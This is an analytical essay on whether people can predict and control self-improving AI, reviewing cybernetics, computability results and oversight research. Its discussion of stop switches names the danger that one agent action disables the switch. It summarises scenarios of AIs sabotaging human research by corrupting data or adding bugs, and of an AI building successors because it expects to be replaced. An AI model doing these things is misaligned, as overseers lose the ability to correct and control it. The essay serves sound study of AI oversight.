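*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports worse results for explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes. Before the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations did not help other AIs predict their behaviour. The training helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Explanations may therefore be least reliable in the cases that overseers worry about most.

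Most of these predictors were AI models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people predicted a chatbot's character from the instructions they had given it. Their predictions correlated with the measured traits, but they overestimated its desirable traits and underestimated its tendency to flatter. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a small usability study of people new to AI agents, found that the agents often behaved differently from what users expected, and that users based their expectations mainly on what had already happened.

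None of these studies followed the same overseers through successive versions of a self-improving system. *Control Entropy* proposes a similar study, which would measure how accurately people predict an AI as they delegate more to it, and mentions that an experiment is under way. A useful version would keep the tasks fixed and give only half the overseers instructions, release notes and test results. The theorem predicts a decline in accuracy only for the overseers without this information, and even they might improve if the system came to behave more as people expect.

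## Can people control a system whose actions they cannot predict?

*Control Entropy* defines control partly as prediction, so worse prediction means less control by definition. Elsewhere, prediction and control often exist without each other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead but cannot stop it, while a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise in this sense, because it happens whatever people do. Prediction isn't part of the definition, and it matters only where people need it to reach their goals. A delivery company, for example, controls its deliveries by giving drivers routes, schedules and bonuses, without needing to know when each driver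 will change lanes.

### Correcting errors instead of forecasting them

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a heated water bath with a thermostat. The thermostat cannot detect that someone is about to put a cold flask in the water. It switches on the heat only after the temperature drops.

People can often oversee an AI in the same way. Suppose a supervisor can read every refund decision an agent makes in a log and reverse it within a day. The supervisor's uncertainty about each decision, H(A|U), is 2 bits before the agent acts and zero once the supervisor has read the log. The supervisor can still make sure that every customer gets the right result.

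This method always lets some errors through. The water has to cool a little before the heater responds, because the thermostat acts only on changes in temperature. Small errors are acceptable in refunds, but not when an agent might delete the only copy of a database.

Ashby contrasts the thermostat with a mouse that runs for its hole when it sees a cat, before the cat strikes. The mouse needs an early warning, but it doesn't need to predict the cat's exact path. Similarly, when an agent asks for permission to delete files, an overseer can refuse without knowing which files it would have deleted. Detailed prediction matters most when an action does lasting harm, happens too fast for anyone to intervene and gives no early warning.

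### Predicting the result but not the moves

Someone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who want a program to play better than they do must therefore give up predicting its exact moves unaided. Yet the stronger the program becomes, the more confident they can be that it will win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* calls this combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable result "Vingean uncertainty". The term comes from Yudkowsky's work on AI alignment and refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about characters much smarter than himself.

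Suppose an observer thinks that eight moves are equally likely in some position, but is 99 per cent sure that the program will win. The observer has 3 bits of uncertainty about the move and only 0.08 bits about the result. A player who chose every move at random from eight options would be just as hard to predict from move to move, but would probably lose to a strong opponent. The entropy of the moves is the same for both players, so it does not measure how much the observer knows about the result.

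An overseer can plan around the result they expect from a system without knowing how it will get there. For example, a company that uses an AI to schedule its lorries may not foresee the schedule, but it can expect the parcels to arrive on time. Arbital also considers agents that build more capable successors. These agents face a similar problem, because they have to judge a successor without knowing each of its future actions.

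The forecast depends on knowing what the system is trying to do. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but developers mostly have to infer a trained model's goals from its behaviour. Suppose an overseer is 90 per cent sure that a system has the intended goal, and the system achieves whatever goal it has half of the time. The chance that it achieves the intended goal is 45 per cent, and the chance that it achieves an unwanted one is 5 per cent. If improvement raises its success rate to 99 per cent, the chance that it achieves the intended goal rises to about 89 per cent, but the chance that it achieves an unwanted one roughly doubles, to about 10 per cent.

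An overseer can know an AI's goal without knowing how the AI will pursue it. For example, the overseer may be sure that an AI will raise sales but not know whether it will advertise honestly or deceive customers.

People can also gain assurance from limits on what a system can affect. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. This confidence would hold even if the novice had misunderstood the program's goal. It is harder to be as confident about an AI with internet access and permission to run code, because it can affect far more of the world.

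### How many responses does an overseer need?

The law of requisite variety, applied earlier to an AI that deals with customers' problems, also applies to people who deal with an AI. In that case, the AI's actions are the disturbances.

Ashby presents the law as a game played on a table of outcomes, where each row is a disturbance and each column is a response. One player picks a row, then the regulator sees that choice and picks a column, which determines the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same.

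Suppose a regulator faces 16 equally likely disturbances (4 bits) and has four possible responses (at most 2 bits). Two disturbances can lead to the same outcome only if the regulator responds to them differently. With four responses, it can bring at most four disturbances to any one outcome, so there must be at least four outcomes. Each outcome has a probability of at most 1/4, so at least 2 bits of variation remain.

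If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, the general proof is short:

H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

The first step holds because knowing the response cannot increase average uncertainty about the outcome. The second step is Ashby's assumption stated in terms of entropy, and the last step uses the same identity as control entropy.

Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) point out in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* that I(D;R) is the information the regulator can use to reach its goal. Variety alone is not enough for control. A regulator that chooses among four responses at random has 2 bits of variety, but its responses carry no information about the disturbance, so all 4 bits remain in the outcome.

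Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, an AI's varied behaviour can also be a source of human control. Ashby describes a regulator that must obey a controller, who chooses the target. If the regulator can reach any target despite every disturbance, the controller has complete control over the outcome. In Ashby's example, a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, but the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero. Likewise, an obedient AI could vary its actions a great deal to give its user exactly the intended result, and the user would not have to predict any of them. This depends on the AI obeying, which the law assumes.

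### One response for many actions

The formula that Cody and colleagues use does not mention Ashby's assumption about the columns. In the oversight of AI, that assumption often fails.

Suppose one of the overseer's four responses is a switch that stops the agent, whatever it is doing. All 16 cells in that column then contain "stopped". The overseer can therefore remove all the variation in outcomes without knowing which action the agent was taking. This would work even if the limits of computation made the agent's behaviour impossible to predict.

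Ashby allows for such cases. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum becomes

minimum H(E) = H(D) − log₂ k − H(R)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. For an overseer who only ever uses the switch, H(R) is zero and k is 16, so the minimum is 4 − 4 − 0 = 0 bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of built-in reduction "buffering". It warns that a popular version of the law, which requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, does not hold in general. A bacterium, for example, can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet this is normally enough to find food and avoid poisons in a complex environment.

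A hard restriction can reduce the variation in outcomes before anyone responds. Suppose an agent is equally likely to request any of 16 payments, and the bank automatically refuses the 12 that exceed a limit. This leaves five possible outcomes: the four permitted payments, with a probability of 1/16 each, and a refusal, with a probability of 3/4. The entropy of the outcomes falls from 4 bits to about 1.3, although the agent's requests are as varied as before.

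All this assumes that the switch and the limit work. If one of the agent's 16 actions disables the switch, that row no longer ends in "stopped". Self-improvement could create such an action, and a single one could end the overseer's control. This is a more serious danger than variety in general, which could include a thousand new ways to word an email without affecting the switch. Stopping the system may also come too late to prevent harm, or be unsafe if the system is running a hospital's power supply.

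Stopping everything also stops the useful work. To block only harmful actions, an overseer has to recognise them, which takes much less information than identifying the exact action each time. If 4 of the 16 actions are harmful, a perfect check for harm provides about 0.8 bits, compared with 4 bits for the exact action. In practice, the difficulty is building a check that also recognises harmful actions nobody has seen before.

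How much detail an overseer needs depends on the problem. In *Special Operations Forces*, a study that applies requisite variety to the military, Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) observe that a robot built to catch a baseball needs to know the ball's mass, position and path, but can ignore the vibrations of its atoms. They also argue that large-scale responses are poorly suited to fine-grained problems. The muscles that catch a baseball, for example, cannot remove a bacterium, but the immune system can. Similarly, a stop switch can halt an agent that is writing faulty software, but it cannot find the fault. Someone has to examine the code, and a manager who receives only a summary may not have the necessary details.

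### Does control require a model of the system?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually stated as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this meant that people had to be able to simulate an AI to control it, they would have less control over an AI they were less able to predict.

The usual criticism is that the theorem proves much less than its slogan suggests. It shows that, among regulators that keep the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, the simplest always gives the same response to the same system state. "Model" here means only this mapping from states to responses. A thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is warm has such a mapping, but no internal picture of the room. If a stop switch always leads to the same outcome, even a regulator that presses it whatever the system's state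 satisfies the theorem.

Chin and colleagues argue from the theorem that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment, including the later effects of an intervention. This is sensible advice, especially when a correction could make the original problem worse, but it goes beyond what the theorem proves.

Low entropy also doesn't prove that a regulator has reached the right state, as the example of the agent that wrongly refused every refund shows. Girolami and colleagues therefore suggest judging regulation by a cost function, which scores outcomes according to the task.

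Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit a controller observes lets it remove at most 1 more bit of entropy than it could by acting blindly, but this limit does not determine how much an overseer has to observe. Suppose a controller wants to set a dial with 16 equally likely positions to zero. If it can only turn the dial by a chosen number of places, turning it blindly leaves every position equally likely, so the controller has to observe all 4 bits of the dial's position to be certain of success.

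If the dial had a reset button that returned it to zero from any position, an overseer could remove all 4 bits without looking at the dial. How much an overseer has to observe depends on the available tools. The limit also doesn't guarantee that an observation will be useful, since learning the colour of the dial, for example, would not help to set it.

### How much can one person oversee?

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a system for governing AI agents in large companies. They argue that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". In their view, the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially as companies add agents, tools and autonomy, while human cognitive variety stays fixed. They require oversight to satisfy

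H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where O is the oversight system and A is the behaviour it has to regulate. But the right-hand side is the mutual information I(A;O), which can never be greater than H(O). The inequality therefore holds for any oversight at all. A supervisor who approves everything satisfies it, because both sides are zero. So does one who approves or rejects each action by tossing a coin, with 1 bit on the left and zero on the right.

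To make it a real test, a company has to specify how much uncertainty it will tolerate. If H(A|O) may be at most r bits, oversight needs

H(O) ≥ H(A) − r

If a system's behaviour has 4 bits of entropy and the tolerance is 1 bit, oversight needs at least 3 bits of variety, so an overseer with only four responses (2 bits) fails. With a tolerance of 2 bits, the same overseer might succeed. The tolerance cannot be derived mathematically, because it depends on which differences between actions matter. Telukunta and colleagues describe H(A) as the entropy of behaviour "requiring regulation", which allows for such a choice, but they do not give a value for the tolerance.

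Their second condition is more useful:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

V is variety, and G is the gain from tools such as automatic case sorting, summaries and AI-assisted supervision (whose reliability is a separate question). Unlike the first condition, this one can fail. If staff can handle 200 different cases a day and the agents produce 10,000 a day at peak times, G must be at least 50.

The claim about combinatorial growth needs qualifying, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the uncertainty about which one will occur. If 100 agents each choose independently among four equally likely actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, but the total entropy is only 200 bits, or 2 bits per agent. If every agent copies the same leader, the total is 2 bits. Even linear growth, though, would eventually overwhelm a fixed number of people who had to respond to each agent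 separately. Interactions add to the problem, since the number of pairs rises from 45 with 10 agents to 4,950 with 100. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the better a company becomes at deploying agents automatically, the sooner its human overseers will be unable to keep up, unless it also improves their tools.

This is a good argument about oversight in which a person responds to each action, but many of the controls that Telukunta and colleagues recommend do not require this. They include spending caps that the agent cannot change, access only to the tools it needs, and automatic shutdown when it breaks a rule. Companies still have to design these controls for the whole group of agents. A cap of £50 on each of 10,000 agents would let them spend £500,000 in total, so the company also needs a cap on the group's spending.

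The variety that staff face also depends on what they can see. In one hypothetical case from the same paper, an agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records this in a shared memory. Other agents then lock accounts and isolate devices, which produces thousands of plausible alerts. Staff who saw only the alerts would face thousands of apparently separate problems, but someone who knew the cause could correct the original record and stop the error from spreading.

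An overseer can direct a system without knowing everything about it. Taking in all the information in a GPT-4-class model would take an operator about 190 years at 30 million bits a week, the threshold that *Control Entropy* sets.

An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* shows how little information control can need. A ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of 50 rudder positions every second. The maximum flow of commands is

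(log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50 ≈ 0.6 + 5.6 = 6.3 bits per second

Ashby notes that this is normally enough to regulate the ship fully. A complete description of the ship, its crew and the sea would contain vastly more information, but the captain does not need it to reach port.

People's capacity is still a serious limit, and in one respect tighter than the paper's threshold. A supervisor who takes a minute over each decision can judge 2,400 cases in a 40-hour week. If each decision is only to approve or reject, they carry at most 2,400 bits in total, far below 30 million. If the agent takes a million actions a week, the supervisor can judge fewer than 1 in 400. The burden depends on how many actions need human judgement and how long each takes to judge, so it can grow even if the model becomes no more complex. A more capable model may also do work that takes longer to judge.

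### Losing control without superintelligence

Control can also weaken when people have too few ways to respond, even if no AI is trying to take over. Chin and colleagues argue that this can happen with systems far less capable than a superintelligence. For example, a company has fewer ways to deal with problems if it dismisses staff because it wrongly believes that AI can replace them, or if its remaining staff lose skills they no longer practise.

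AI can also create more problems for people to handle. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts swamped with fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake papers. If a journal can review 1,000 papers a year and receives 3,000, its editors may have predicted the increase exactly and still not have enough reviewers. They lose some control of the journal even though the AI that wrote the fake papers has not gained any.

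Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system *can* do (its intrinsic variety) and what it *will* do (its effective variety). A powerful heating system may not keep a house warm in a blizzard if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, a supervisor who can overrule an AI but always accepts its advice provides little real control. Giving people more powers will not help if they lack the time or confidence to use them.

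These examples show that control can weaken well before AI becomes superintelligent, but not that the loss must be permanent or grow with every improvement. A journal can limit submissions or recruit more reviewers. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, which depends on whose control is at stake and over which goals. Their definition of losing control is broad enough to cover many ordinary failures, such as a journal being swamped with fake papers written by humans.

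People can lose control to an AI even if they can predict it perfectly. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, from the American research organisation RAND, measures human agency partly by which groups can settle a decision. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote, and AI systems take over three of the seats. The AIs can then settle any question without a human vote. Even if everyone knows in advance how the AIs will vote, so that H(A|U) is zero, the two remaining people cannot decide anything without an AI's vote.

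RAND also warns about AI systems that determine which options reach human decision-makers. If an AI cuts a list of 50 suppliers to two, a manager may correctly predict both names and still be unable to choose any of the other 48. To choose one of those, the manager needs the power to reopen the list.

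## Do the limits of computation make a self-improving system unpredictable?

A stop switch can interrupt an action even if nobody foresaw it. But some actions do lasting harm before anyone can intervene, so an overseer needs a warning before they happen. Several writers argue from computer science that no such warning can be fully reliable.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero finishes, while one that counts up from zero until it reaches a negative number never does. A third program, only a few lines long, tries every odd number in turn and stops at the first perfect one. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. No mathematician has found an odd perfect number or proved that there isn't one, so nobody knows whether this program would stop.

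The halting problem is to find a single method that, given any program's text and input, always determines correctly and in a finite time whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

Suppose a program called Halts could always predict correctly whether a program would stop on a given input. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary then runs for ever if the prediction is that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts predicts it will do. This contradicts the assumption that Halts is always correct, so Halts cannot exist.

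In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it will ever grant a refund above £50. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to safety. They imagine a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people. They describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs another program in isolation and harms people if and only if that program stops. A checker that was always right about HaltHarm would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

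To get from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent machine, they need some further assumptions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No method can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. A superintelligent machine can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.
3. Deciding whether the machine will harm people therefore means solving the unsolvable problem in premise 1.
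4. Containing the machine means stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise.
5. So nobody can contain a superintelligent machine.

Premise 1 is correct, provided "harm" is defined exactly. Premise 2 is plausible but easy to satisfy, since a laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

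The inference in step 3 is weaker. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a system able to run any program need not run arbitrary ones. People could work through any program by hand, but they have reasons for what they choose to work on. Engineers could likewise design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

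If a machine runs any program it receives as input and gives that program access to harmful actions, predicting whether it will cause harm again runs into the halting problem. Developers therefore have to limit what the machine runs, what it can affect or how long it runs. A time limit is enough to deal with HaltHarm. If a company cuts off every program after an hour, a tester can run an isolated copy on the same input for an hour and see whether it reaches the harmful step.

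Premise 4 requires the guard to judge both harmful and harmless programs correctly. Turing's proof does not rule out a more cautious guard that refuses every program it cannot prove harmless. This guard would never let a harmful program through, but it would also refuse some harmless ones, perhaps including many that people want. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but not zero. The cautious guard's errors would all be unnecessary refusals.

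The remaining claim is that no checker can be right about every program. The Max Planck Society, whose Institute for Human Development employed two members of the team, made a much stronger claim in the headline of its press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is about predicting harm, and it does not show that a spending cap or a stop switch must fail.

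The proof also doesn't depend on self-improvement. HaltHarm doesn't have to be intelligent, and Rice's theorem applies to word processors as much as to AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), acknowledges that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that they are safe. It warns that this confidence might not extend to superintelligence. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which places the same limit on every generation of a self-improving system.

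### What people can prove about a particular program

Suppose a company uses this program to pay refunds:

```
ask the AI for a refund amount, and wait at most 60 seconds
if the answer is a number above 0 and no greater than 50:
    pay that amount in pounds
otherwise:
    pass the case to a person
stop
```

Only one line of the program pays money. That line runs at most once, because nothing in the program repeats, and only if the amount is £50 or less. The program therefore never pays more than £50 in a single run. It also always stops, because the wait has a limit.

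This proof doesn't depend on how the AI works. The limit would hold even if the AI chose amounts at random or rewrote itself a thousand times, as long as it could not change these lines or pay by another route, and the computer ran the program correctly. The company can then be certain that payments will stay within the limit, even if it can't predict the AI's answers.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a general version of this design. A "judge" program checks each output of a model that always halts, and replaces any output it rejects with one known to be acceptable. The paper also proposes building systems from components proven to have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it. This would give an unlimited number of provably safe systems, although no method could recognise every safe system.

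Programmers can also use a restricted language such as Coq, which is for writing programs and proofs together. Every Coq program that passes the built-in checks will halt, as a commenter notes in the online discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source*. However, Coq also rejects some programs that would have halted.

A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. The 2016 version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper gives the example of "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The best five-state machine found had run for 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others were unresolved, so nobody could be sure that none of them would beat it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases with a proof checked in Coq. There is still no method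 that works for machines of every size.

### Learned models and undefined harm

The proof about the refund program doesn't examine how the AI works inside, so it doesn't show whether a customer deserved the money. To prove that a customer did, someone would have to reason about the model itself. Programmers can write ordinary software with a proof in mind, but training finds a neural network's weights by trial and adjustment, without producing a proof about them.

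The obstacle to prediction is mostly the amount of computation required. As Melo and colleagues explain, a network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input. But an input of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may never halt, but limiting the number of steps ensures that it does.

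Verification has made progress, but only on narrower questions. CSER mentions a proof that an operating system was correctly implemented. The best-known case is seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Its original proof, completed in 2009, ran to about 200,000 lines. For neural networks, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that certain aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 neurons each, had specific safety properties. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they mostly prove narrow properties, such as that a slight change to an image will not alter the label the network gives it. As far as published work shows, by 2026 nobody had proved anything as broad as "this model does not deceive its users" about a large language model.

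This is partly because nobody has written an exact definition of deception or harm that covers every situation. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their imaginary machine an instruction, HarmHumans, that they define as harmful. Melo and colleagues likewise assume that a judge program already captures what people want, and recognise that writing it would be the main practical difficulty. If the definition is wrong, people can be falsely reassured by a valid proof.

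### Yampolskiy's arguments

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a different argument that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. That would contradict the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

This generalises the point about Deep Blue's chess moves, and makes it unlikely that unaided people could predict every decision. But a person might work out in a year what the machine decides in a second, and doing so would not make them as intelligent as the machine. The proof also does not cover predictions of particular decisions or of results. Yampolskiy grants that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour, and that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

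He also suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. If this were right, each round of self-improvement would make the system more surprising, unless people improved as well. But he offers no measurements to support the rule, and it has clear exceptions. When a chess position has one obvious winning move, a strong player is easier to predict than a beginner, who may miss it. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, too, the most capable models were easier to predict than the weaker ones.

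Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concentrates on recursively self-improving superintelligence because he considers it the worst case. He reasons that a method that could control such a system could also control simpler ones. But a proof that the worst case is uncontrollable would not apply to every self-improving system. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

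Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people who keep control can give harmful orders, and people who hand over decisions no longer have control. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car could stop at once in the middle of the motorway, pull over at the first safe place, or guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. A car that didn't wait for orders could take the passenger to a gym because it had decided that a workout would be good for them.

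This shows a trade-off, but it implies impossibility only if "safety" means a complete guarantee. Yampolskiy sets that standard, arguing that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. By that standard, though, people don't safely control cars, aircraft or nuclear power stations either. A demand for certainty may be reasonable for the most dangerous systems, but a system can fall short of it and still be under human control.

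### Proving that the next version is safe

A property that people have proved about one version of a self-modifying system may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under some technical conditions, if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no method can decide for every program whether the change will preserve its safety status.

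Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose each version of the refund program greets customers with a new version number but copies the £50 test exactly. Its behaviour changes every time, but the original has the limit and each successor inherits it from the one before, so no version can ever pay more than £50. This proof holds even if the same rewriting rule would make some unrelated program dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that such a system is not fully general, but then the proof depends on restricting the system's changes, not on ending them.

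The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would be an improvement. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a formal description of its own code, hardware and environment, and a measure of how useful each result would be. Alongside its normal work, it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite has greater expected usefulness than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof search.

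An overseer of a Gödel machine might be unable to predict its next rewrite, but would know that the rewrite was provably useful by the original measure. This guarantees safety only if that measure and the machine's description of the world are right. The machine would also miss useful changes that it could not prove were useful, and proofs about a realistic environment are probably far too hard to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests its changes instead of requiring proofs.

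In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a more theoretical difficulty, the "Löbian obstacle", which arises when a system must trust successors that reason as powerfully as it does. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot examine each of the successor's future actions, so it needs a general argument that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

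T cannot supply the claim that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that for any statement S:

if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S

T can therefore prove "if S is provable in T, then S is true" only if T already proves S. If T proved this for every statement S, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T with the added assumption that T's proofs are reliable, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 rounds the successor uses plain T, and the series has no weaker system for the next one to use. Each generation may be more capable in practice, but it must reason from weaker assumptions than the one before.

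The obstacle limits what a system can prove about successors like itself. It does not show that those successors are unsafe or prevent people outside the system from accepting T's reliability as an extra assumption. *Logical Induction*, a later paper by Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), replaces certainty with probability. It describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, under certain conditions, comes to trust its own future judgements. The procedure is much too slow to use and provides only part of what a self-modifying agent would need.

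Engineers might accept a small total risk. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's view that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. If each round carries an independent 1 per cent risk of losing the intended goal, the chance of at least one failure in 100 rounds is about 63 per cent. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each round, the total never exceeds 2 per cent, however many rounds follow. Better checking might reduce the risk this way, or more capable successors might become harder to check. The theorems about computation do not show which is more likely.

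### Would an AI want to improve itself?

An AI deciding whether to build a more capable successor faces much the same uncertainty as people do. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this uncertainty gives the AI a reason not to build one. He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

His example is an AI rewarded in training for making paper clips. It may have learned to value bending metal, because that is how it earned its rewards. If it trains a successor on the same rewards, the successor may find that casting paper clips is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. The two would then compete for metal. The original cannot simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that neither it nor anyone else can interpret.

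Salib thinks AIs will probably learn to recognise this danger first, then to improve themselves, and then to align their successors. He reasons that AI research requires an understanding of goals and capabilities, and that building an aligned system is harder than building a merely capable one. He therefore predicts that if the decision were left to AIs, progress would level off at around human ability until somebody solved alignment.

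The argument depends on what the AI expects to happen if it does not build a successor. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of achieving its goal without one. A successor with the same goal would have a 90 per cent chance of achieving it, and a successor with a different goal would have no chance. The AI should then build a successor only if the chance of passing on its goal is above about 56 per cent. But if it expects people to replace it soon, and its own chance is therefore 5 per cent, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. Salib himself notes that companies are likely to stop running obsolete models.

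An AI could also improve itself with less risk to itself by writing better tools or obtaining faster hardware without retraining, though Salib warns that even extra speed might change its goals. His argument applies only to systems that understand their own goals and act on them, so it doesn't cover a narrow tool that people use to build better AI. People could also still improve AI themselves.

Salib's argument challenges the claim that self-improvement must run out of control because nobody can foresee what a successor will do. If the AI cannot foresee this either, a cautious AI has a reason to stop improving itself. If it can ensure that its successors keep its goals, then reliable alignment methods exist, and people might be able to learn them. But people might not learn them in time, or the methods might work only for an AI with abilities that people lack.

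An AI's reluctance to improve itself would not necessarily leave people in control. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to prevent dangerous improvements, for example by showing each other their code, and might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. Such sabotage could prevent a superintelligence, but it would also mean that people had lost control of their own research.

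## Can oversight improve as fast as the systems it oversees?

The rate equation in *Control Entropy* implies that control declines in every round only if alignment work (W) always removes less uncertainty than improvement adds (σ). That depends on what people and their tools can do.

### A race between two rates

Suppose improvement adds 100 units of uncertainty in the first month and alignment work removes 80. If both then grow by 10 per cent a month, the ratio between them stays the same, but the monthly shortfall grows from 20 units to 57 by the twelfth month. Over the year, about 428 units accumulate.

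Now suppose alignment work grows by 15 per cent a month instead. It catches up when

80 × 1.15ᵗ = 100 × 1.10ᵗ

which gives t = ln 1.25 / ln(1.15/1.10), or about five months. Control entropy then begins to fall. By that time about 71 units have accumulated, and alignment work clears them by the end of the tenth month. The recovery comes too late if the system can do irreversible harm in the meantime.

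Alignment work that starts ahead can also fall behind if it grows slightly more slowly than improvement. If it begins at 120 units but grows by only 9 per cent a month, improvement overtakes it after about 20 months.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either rate in these units. The example shows only that the answer depends on where the two rates start and how fast each grows. The rates also affect each other, since a model that helps build a less familiar successor can also help people test it.

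### What models of self-improvement imply for overseers

Most mathematical models of self-improvement describe how capability grows and have no variable for what an overseer knows. They are still relevant because they suggest how much time overseers would have.

In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that resistance may rise too, as the easy improvements run out. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate, and even a slowly growing team of overseers might keep up. Benthall also argued that a system can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself, because it eventually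 needs faster hardware or new data. That limit matters more for an isolated program than for one whose developer keeps buying both.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, asked when capability, I, would become infinite in a finite time. It does so if

dI/dt ≥ aIᵖ, with a > 0 and p > 1

For example, if capability, I, starts at 1, a is 0.1 per year and p is 2, I becomes infinite in ten years. If growth is proportional to capability (p = 1), I doubles about every seven years but never becomes infinite.

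Real machines reach limits on power, memory and bandwidth long before their capability could become infinite, and Jafari and colleagues derive ceilings on growth from these limits. In their model, a fixed power supply rules out a runaway as long as the gain from each unit of processing rises no faster than capability. Power caps, deliberate slowdowns and evaluation gates (tests a system must pass before going further) can also prevent one. But preventing a runaway in this sense doesn't ensure that oversight keeps up. In the invented example, both rates grew exponentially without ever becoming infinite, and the shortfall still widened.

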